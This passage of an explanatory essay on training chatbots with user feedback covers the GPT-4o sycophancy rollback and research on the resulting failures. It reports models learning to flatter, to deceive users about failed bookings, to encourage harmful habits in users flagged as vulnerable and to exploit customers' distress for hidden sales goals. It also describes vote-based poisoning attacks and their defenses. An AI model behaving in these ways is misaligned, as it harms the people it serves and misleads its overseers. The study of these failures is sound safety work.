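The company would see retention rise from 41 to 67 percent over three rounds, but the product would get worse for people who want a plain tone. By the end, almost everyone still in that group would be a newcomer who will soon leave. If both groups had rated equally often, the tone would have stayed at 0 and neither group would have gained.

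These numbers exaggerate the speed of the process, since few products lose most of their users in every round. The loop also requires that people leave when they are dissatisfied and that improving the model for one group makes it worse for the other. The second condition can easily hold when users disagree about tone, but it often won't hold for programming, because feedback from heavy users that makes code more reliable helps light users too. Later papers vary the reasons for leaving. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) includes a feeling of unfair treatment as well as actual errors, and *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) bases each person's decision on how well the model handled their own data.

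A group can disappear even if it starts out as large as the others and rates as often. In another simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each, and the model was similarly accurate for both. Chance eventually gave one group slightly more influence, and after 500 rounds the other had almost vanished from the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues also had crowdworkers copy out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. The workers then said whether they would keep using the system, and the team used their 1,000 responses to simulate the feedback loop. With ordinary training, retention for African-American English was about 70 percent. It rose to 85 percent with a method that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst, though the other group did slightly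 worse. The experiment supports the idea that people are less willing to stay when a model suits them badly, but it relied on what workers said they would do, and they did not choose which dialect to write in.

A series of A/B tests can hide this kind of decline. People who quit because of one version are in neither test group when the company tests the next. Each release can therefore do better than the last among the users who remain, even as a whole group of earlier users leaves.

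## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Users had liked the updated version in A/B tests. This is probably the best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used chatbot worse, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

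### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and said little about it in the release notes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality.

Users soon began sharing examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports that he asked for feedback on an outline and got back "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer." OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them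 to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which did not require retraining the model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new instructions. According to Goldman, the old ones told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe," and the new ones told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." If the texts are genuine, the instructions may have caused some of the flattery and training the rest. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that telling a model not to flatter people might only teach it to avoid flattery they would notice.

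On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's account of the training fault

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account published on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data.

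OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

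An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.20 below a plain one. A new thumbs reward adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's relative score, and the other changes halve the main reward's penalty for flattery. The last column uses the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with β = 10 and a starting model that writes both kinds of answer equally often.

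| Invented example | Flattering answer's lead on the main reward | Lead from thumbs | Total lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Thumbs reward only | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 38% |
| Other changes only | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 27% |
| All changes together | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 62% |

The plain answer stays ahead of the flattering one after either change alone, but falls behind when the two are combined. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. In the example, a test for flattery would have given some warning even before the changes were combined, because each one at least doubles the flattery. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process.

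OpenAI has not said what its primary reward signal was or how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy the new reward caused. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the system learned to favor answers that immediately pleased the customer over answers that helped. This description captures the danger of such a reward, but it makes the cause sound simpler than OpenAI's account does.

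Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams examined the update after the rollback and found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This simpler explanation is consistent with OpenAI's statement that user approval played a part, but it leaves out the other changes.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns and later called that decision "the wrong call."

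The Times investigation adds details that OpenAI has not published. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

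Three employees also said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI mainly needed better tests if testers missed the problem, but it needed to change how it made the decision if they identified the problem and were overruled.

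The A/B test was also a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI had added users' approval to the training reward and then judged the result largely by users' approval. If people give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, training will encourage flattery and the model will also do better on the test. The expert testers' impressions were less precise, but they were independent of the ratings.

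### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI said the version it restored had more balanced behavior. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, which had come out in late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

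Some of the sycophancy therefore began before the update that OpenAI withdrew. In March, Altman and other executives had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot have caused GG's sycophancy.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues that describes an older kind of user feedback. People involved in training GPT-4o told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on the users' choices. OpenAI called this method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization." Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better on internal tests of science and reasoning,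 but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase in daily users was a "'wow' bump." Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

If this is right, user approval had been shaping GPT-4o for about a year before the April update. OpenAI's first statement partly supports this, because it describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. The April update apparently added a separate reward based on those ratings.

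### Whether heavy users were responsible

Heavy users could have caused the sycophancy only if they supplied much of the feedback and liked agreeable answers more than other users did. OpenAI has published no figures on either point. It blamed short-term feedback, which is a separate problem from giving heavy users too much weight.

HH increased return visits, which is weak evidence against the heavy-user explanation. People who already used ChatGPT every day could not raise that measure, so most of the gain probably came from people who used it less. The side-by-side choices are harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have counted them without adjusting for how much each person used ChatGPT.

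OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH after its release, but their complaints are not good evidence of what most heavy users thought. People who post about ChatGPT are probably heavier users than average, and somebody who gets 200 compliments a day may tire of them sooner than somebody who gets two. Still, heavy users who complain in public may not be typical of heavy users in general.

The public complaints do not show that users in general disliked the update. If one user in 100,000 would complain publicly, a test with 100,000 people would produce about one complaint, while a release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce about 5,000. OpenAI could see good test results followed by an outcry even if testers and users overall had the same opinions.

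Some of the people whom sycophancy may have harmed were heavy users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters also describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day. The research by OpenAI and MIT mentioned earlier also linked the heaviest use to the worst average outcomes. These findings suggest who was most exposed to the model, but they don't show whose ratings had trained it.

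OpenAI could test the heavy-user explanation if it still has the ratings from before the update, along with an anonymous tag for each user and a record of how much they used ChatGPT. It would first calculate what share of the ratings came from the heaviest users, and whether those users rated agreeable answers higher than other users did. It could then train a second reward model that gave every user equal weight, and score responses from HH and GG with both reward models.

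If the original reward model scored HH higher and the equal-weight one scored GG higher, heavy users' extra influence would be a large part of the explanation. If both scored HH higher, the problem would be what people approve of when they first read an answer. Equal weighting could also shrink HH's lead without removing it, which would suggest that both causes contributed.

The A/B results would help too, if OpenAI separated them by how much each person had used ChatGPT before the test. OpenAI could also repeat the April training without the thumbs reward and leave everything else the same. That would show how much the reward contributed to the sycophancy, though not which users' ratings were responsible. OpenAI could run this experiment even if it no longer knows who gave which rating.

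### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI committed to treating a model's personality, reliability and tendency to hallucinate or deceive as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This commitment directly addresses the decision to release HH. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates.

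Another proposal was an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models and give direct feedback before release. The volunteers might notice things that can't be seen by counting clicks. But people who volunteer to test an unfinished chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts, so their feedback could give heavy users more influence than they already have.

In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," and would explore democratic ways for the public to influence ChatGPT's default behavior. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback," but did not explain how. The company was also working on measuring whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, not only whether people had liked an answer in the moment.

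In the same statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, since this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

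Monthly return is a reasonable thing for a company to track, and it depends less on a passing impression than a thumbs-up does. But HH had reportedly increased daily return too. A count of visits doesn't distinguish someone who came back because ChatGPT fixed their spreadsheet from someone who came back because it called them a genius.

Competition soon gave OpenAI more reason to value both return visits and ratings. Four employees told the Times that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by year's end. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," and gave topping LM Arena as an example. The Journal reported that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on such signals.

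A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, according to the report that Low reprints. OpenAI may well have found a safer balance, but outsiders can't judge how much has changed without knowing the old and new weights on user feedback.

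### How protest brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and, by the company's own measurements, the new model was much less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives the figures. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the rate fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying subscribers.

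Some of those subscribers found GPT-5 cold and wanted the old model back, and a few described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Others missed it for their work. The developer Simon Willison quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations, and who said that GPT-5 made it harder to work in the same way. Willison himself mainly used models for research and programming, and he said he wouldn't know how to test one for emotional nuance.

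OpenAI quickly reversed its decision and made GPT-4o available to paying users. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, says it came days after the launch.

Users can also influence OpenAI through public protest, which doesn't pass through a reward model. A thumbs-up is one of millions, and its influence depends on how many other people click. A Reddit post can reach the chief executive directly, so what matters more is how strongly people feel, how visible they are and perhaps whether they pay. Someone who uses ChatGPT for only an hour a week but is deeply attached to it may have a tiny signal share and still protest effectively.

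Protests can also show how much people care, which comparisons could not do in the earlier example of the college advice chatbot. OpenAI learned from the August protests that some people had built projects and habits around GPT-4o and needed time to switch. But people who benefit from a change often have no reason to say so. Someone who avoided a bad investment because of GPT-5's advice might not know that GPT-4o might have encouraged it, and would be unlikely to campaign to keep the new model.

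The April and August protests also pushed OpenAI in opposite directions. Users first complained that GPT-4o was too flattering, and less than four months later users complained that its replacement wasn't warm enough. These may have been mostly different people, but one person could have joined both protests without contradiction, since it's possible to want warmth without flattery.

Restoring GPT-4o as an option had little effect on other users, because nobody had to choose it. But the protest also influenced the newer models. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (Plus and Pro are paid plans) had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The changes included improvements to personality and creative work, and controls for choosing a friendlier style or adjusting the model's warmth. OpenAI has not said how much of the feedback went into these optional controls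 and how much into the default personality.

### Retirement and the 0.1 percent

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI said the newer models offered the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

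Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this small fraction amounts to about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT has 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger.

The figure also understates how popular the model was among those who could use it. GPT-4o had returned only for paying subscribers, who had to select it instead of the default. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access. Anyone who chose GPT-4o twice a week would also be missing from most days' counts. Even so, the great majority of subscribers had evidently switched to other models.

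OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A similar fraction of users remained on GPT-4o, but nothing published shows that the two groups were the same people. Some of the remaining users may simply have preferred how GPT-4o wrote fiction.

Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman that February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Some users began building their own versions through OpenAI's API, where the model was still available. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on the planned date.

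In August, Altman had said that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. This gave the company a usage figure to weigh against the protests. Counting each daily user once measures demand more fairly than counting messages or posts, but it gives the same weight to someone who would barely notice losing the model as to someone who would grieve over it.

### OpenAI's position in late 2026

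OpenAI's most recent major statement on how its models should behave is the October 29, 2026 update to the Model Spec, its public rulebook. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new rules, models should not tell people what they think those people want to hear.

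This change is smaller than it may sound. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, but in April 2025 no evaluation in the release process checked whether the model followed that rule.

According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and says it is testing new ways to train them on its values. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the journalist's five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person are weak evidence, and the reductions in sycophancy that OpenAI measured for GPT-5 date from several models ago.

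## What training can learn from a small minority of users

The GPT-4o update changed how ChatGPT talked to almost everyone, so people noticed within days. Training on user feedback could also change how a chatbot treats only a few people, which would be much harder to notice. This could happen even if those people supplied little of the feedback.

A reward model that can distinguish groups of users by their conversations can score a different answer highest for each group, as the example of warm and plain answers showed. This is dangerous when one of those groups approves of answers that harm its members.

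### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The researchers trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process with new conversations.

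They did this in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking system fails | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

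In these first tests, every simulated user's feedback rewarded such answers. The chatbot had already been through safety training, yet it picked up the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too.

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues mixed vulnerable users, who could be led to approve of harmful answers, with users who could not. The chatbot received notes about each person, similar to ChatGPT's memory, which described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

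In one comparison, a simulated man wrote that he had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him against relapsing and offered to help him find an alternative.

The vulnerable 2 percent of users may have supplied much more than 2 percent of the thumbs-ups. The published procedure ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25 percent as positive examples. If they gave the highest ratings, vulnerable users could have supplied up to 32 percent of those examples.

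### Why treating people differently earns more

Suppose a chatbot can answer candidly or encouragingly when someone asks about a harmful habit.

| Invented example | Candid answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among vulnerable users (2% of ratings) | 30% | 90% |
| Approval among other users (98% of ratings) | 70% | 20% |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, candid answers earn 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 30 = 69.2 percent approval and encouraging ones earn only 21.4 percent. If it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage vulnerable users and be candid with the rest, which earns 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 90 = 70.4 percent. In general,

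$$\sum_g w_g \max_y a_g(y) \;\ge\; \max_y \sum_g w_g\,a_g(y)$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share of the ratings and *a<sub>g</sub>(y)* is its approval of answer *y*. The left side gives each group its favorite answer, and the right side gives everyone the best single answer. The two are equal only if one answer is a favorite of every group.

Training can strongly affect how a model treats vulnerable users even when the overall gain is only 1.2 points. Within a conversation with a recognizably vulnerable user, the encouraging answer leads by 60 points, whether such users are 2 percent of the population or half of it. If the starting model encourages harmful habits 1 percent of the time, then under the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with β = 10, the trained model would encourage them 80 percent of the time with vulnerable users and almost never with other users.

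The group's share of the ratings does not appear in that last calculation, and it matters only because the model needs enough examples to learn the pattern. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a summary for the online forum LessWrong, argues that the number of examples probably matters more than the fraction. It gives the example of Paris, which a language model can discuss well even though the city makes up far less than 5 percent of the training data. If ChatGPT users left 700,000 ratings a week, as in the earlier illustration, 2 percent would be 14,000. Giving every user equal weight would not prevent targeting, because a small group's ratings can be enough to teach the pattern even when their share of the total weight is tiny.

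However, the model has to recognize vulnerable users. In the invented example, encouraging someone increases the expected reward only if there is at least a 45 percent chance that they are vulnerable. When 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a clue has to be about 41 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 45 percent. The notes in the experiment were an unusually clear clue.

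Williams and colleagues also tried removing the notes and giving both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was vulnerable from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users. Half the users in this test were vulnerable, and the researchers expect the figures to change if that proportion does. The 2 percent result therefore may not hold when the chatbot has only weak clues about who is vulnerable.

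A clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. A company could remove every sensitive detail from a chatbot's memory and still leave something that predicts which users will approve.

### Safety training, filters and average scores

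Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

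In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle steering, even in the booking setting, where the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. If slightly worse answers consistently get better ratings, a model may extrapolate to much worse ones, and removing the worst examples would not fix that.

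Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same even when every user in training had been vulnerable, and they matched the original model's when 2 percent were. This is unsurprising, because the tests contained nothing to identify a vulnerable user. Even a test with a realistic mix of users could easily miss the problem. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable and the chatbot harmed 90 percent of them and nobody else, the average rate of harm would be 1.8 percent. Adding safety data improved some scores on the standard tests but didn't remove the harmful behavior.

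A better test would give the chatbot the same question with different user histories, but it would still need to include the right clue, and a company may not know what that is. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

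The simulated users were crude, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic because the booking system always failed and the risky choices in the advice setting turned out well for the user. They did not test with real users, which would have been expensive and, in a setting like therapy, ethically difficult.

Simulated users can also react differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply and became more so, while real users' sycophancy rose only gently. The simulated users also sought a close relationship at a consistently high level, however the chatbot responded. Training on users like these could exaggerate how much users approve of flattery.

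Williams and colleagues respond that their result needs only a small fraction of real people to rate answers this way. That seems plausible, but those people must also leave enough ratings and be recognizable to the model. The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm came from apps known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. This fits their results, though companion apps may also have had weaker safety training or attracted more vulnerable people.

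### Targeting a few people or lowering the bar for everyone

The most informative follow-up is *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026). They trained a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a different method and different simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

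When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the model mostly learned to target those who wanted validation. It told at least 96 percent of them that they were not in the wrong, whether or not they were, and became less likely to excuse other users who were at fault. This reproduces the central pattern that Williams and colleagues found, also with simulated users.

When the goals were hidden, the model became more lenient with everyone. The original model had excused 34 percent of the posters who were at fault, and this share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. The model could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it took the poster's side on weaker grounds. Explicitly asking for honesty hardly helped, since the rate rose by 11 points for people who asked and by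 13 points for those who didn't.

These results fit the reward calculation. The opening messages gave only weak clues about what users wanted, so the model learned something closer to an average, and a minority's effect on an average does depend on its size. If the same trend held at 2 percent, the rate at which the model excuses at-fault posters would rise by less than one percentage point. Two percent of users can therefore have a large effect only when the model recognizes them.

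Real products probably fall in between. Few people announce that they want validation, but a chatbot with memory may learn it over months of conversation. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy also missed the general leniency. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate tests with users who are at fault, including some who ask for honesty.

Current models can exploit vulnerability without having learned it from ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals and had simulated customers mention personal difficulties. One customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. A model told to promote the voucher recommended it because money was tight.

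Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to support the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, this exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was not an issue. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, pushing the hidden goal in at most about 2 percent of replies. The experiment shows that many models can exploit customers this way, but the goal came from their instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often feedback training would produce the same behavior.

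### Votes intended to change the model

The vulnerable users in these experiments were not trying to change anyone else's chatbot, but a hostile user might. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could do this with only the ordinary ability to write prompts and vote on replies. Such a user can't write the model's answers, but can vote for the ones that contain a false claim.

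The researchers mixed hostile votes with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on the result. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 examples were hostile. When choosing between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5 percent of the time before this training and 51 or 65 percent afterward, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50 percent. The attack worked better with false financial news, where the rate rose from 34 to about 81 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

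The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With only 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel a planted claim because that feedback is about other topics. The same 100 votes would probably change a chatbot's default tone much less, because ordinary users rate tone all the time.

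Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern when they planted harmful documents in training data. The number they needed stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. But they wrote the documents themselves, which gave them more control than a voter has.

There is weaker evidence that hostile examples would change a model's answers in ordinary conversation. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animals or the news, the model usually returned to its original answers. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the planted answer only 16 percent of the time. The exception was insecure computer code, which appeared in 60 percent of open-ended answers, perhaps because the model could already write it.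 With a second training method, the reported effect was only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones.

A few hundred votes can therefore change a small model that trains directly on them, and a person who sends 200 messages a day could cast 100 votes in an afternoon. It is unknown whether so few votes could change a commercial chatbot, because companies combine user ratings with other rewards and may filter them.

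### Published defenses

Hillel and colleagues did not test a defense, but other researchers have proposed several. The simplest is to make votes harder to fake. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand votes could change a model's position on Chatbot Arena if the site had no protection. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses, including logins and checks for bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in another simulation, based on 1.7 million past votes, that hundreds of new votes could be enough to change a model's position. A leaderboard can influence a company that wants to top it, even though it is not training data.

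Companies can also give less weight to people whose feedback looks unreliable. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested ways to learn from a chatbot's helpful users while ignoring trolls. The best method is likely to vary between products, because trolls behave differently on each. Like Cai and Li's filter for careless users, these methods could also exclude honest people with unusual tastes.

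Some defenses come with mathematical guarantees. For the training method in *Tuning without Peeking* (2025), the number of votes an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. If a product had a hundred times as many users, an attacker would need ten times as many votes, though those votes would be a smaller share of the total.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median. If four people's preferences score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and a fifth person exaggerates theirs to 10, the average jumps to 2.4 but the median stays at 0.5. The median would also stay at 0.5 if the fifth person sincerely cared that much, such as a low-income student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant. The method also needs enough ratings from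 each person to estimate their preferences, and light users rarely supply that many.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The same researchers prove that if a method never gives any of *k* raters a reason to misreport their preferences, its result in the worst case is *k* times worse than the best possible one.

### Heavy users, vulnerable users and organized raters

The people who give the most feedback are easy to confuse with people a model might exploit or people who try to influence the model.

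| Group | What defines it | What happens if each account counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | They use the product far more than the typical user | They lose their extra influence |
| Vulnerable users | They can be led to approve of answers that harm them | The model can still target them if it recognizes them |
| Organized raters | They coordinate votes to change the model | One account with many votes loses influence, but many accounts do not |

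One person can belong to more than one group, for example by confiding in a chatbot for hours every day and trusting whatever it advises. But someone in a crisis may approve of terrible advice the first time they open the app, and organized raters might hardly use the product except to vote.

Intent also doesn't cleanly separate the groups. Liu and colleagues found people using praise to jailbreak a model. Those people may only have wanted the next answer, but a company that trained on their praise would still reward the model's behavior.

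A company can look for organized raters by checking for shared devices, sudden bursts of votes or many accounts promoting the same claim. These checks would not find vulnerable users, who act alone and sincerely report that they liked the answer.

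## Momentary approval and considered judgment

A person can sincerely like an answer when they first read it and think much less of it a week later, but user feedback nearly always records only the first reaction.

### How a click and a later judgment come apart

A click can differ from the same person's considered judgment for at least five reasons.

| Reason | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | A tenant likes a firm letter to their landlord, not knowing that the law it cites covers only commercial leases |
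| No view of the result | A traveler thanks a chatbot for canceling a flight, then finds the charge on next month's bill |
| Impulse | Someone gives a thumbs-up at 1 a.m. to a furious email to their sister and is ashamed of it at breakfast |
| Politeness | A shopper writes "thanks so much for trying" to a chatbot that found nothing, then goes to another store |
| Change caused by the interaction | After a year of daily praise from a chatbot, an amateur novelist gives a thumbs-down to ordinary criticism |

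Time helps in some of these cases. The traveler will find out when the bill arrives, and the person who wrote to their sister needed a night's sleep. But the tenant could keep liking the letter for years if nobody tells them about the law. The shopper knew from the start that the search had failed, so the only mistake would be to read their thanks as approval. Waiting makes the problem worse for the novelist, because the year of praise has shaped their later judgment too.

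A user's immediate rating can differ from their considered judgment for several reasons at once. Someone who asks whether to confront a friend may be angry, may know only their own side of the story, and will rate the advice before seeing how the friend reacts.

### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this gap, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, a language model classified the conversations for three kinds of risk. Claude might distort what a user believes, for example by confirming a belief that the government is spying on them. It might make moral judgments for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic. Or it could take over personal decisions, for example by scripting the user's every message in a romance.

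| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

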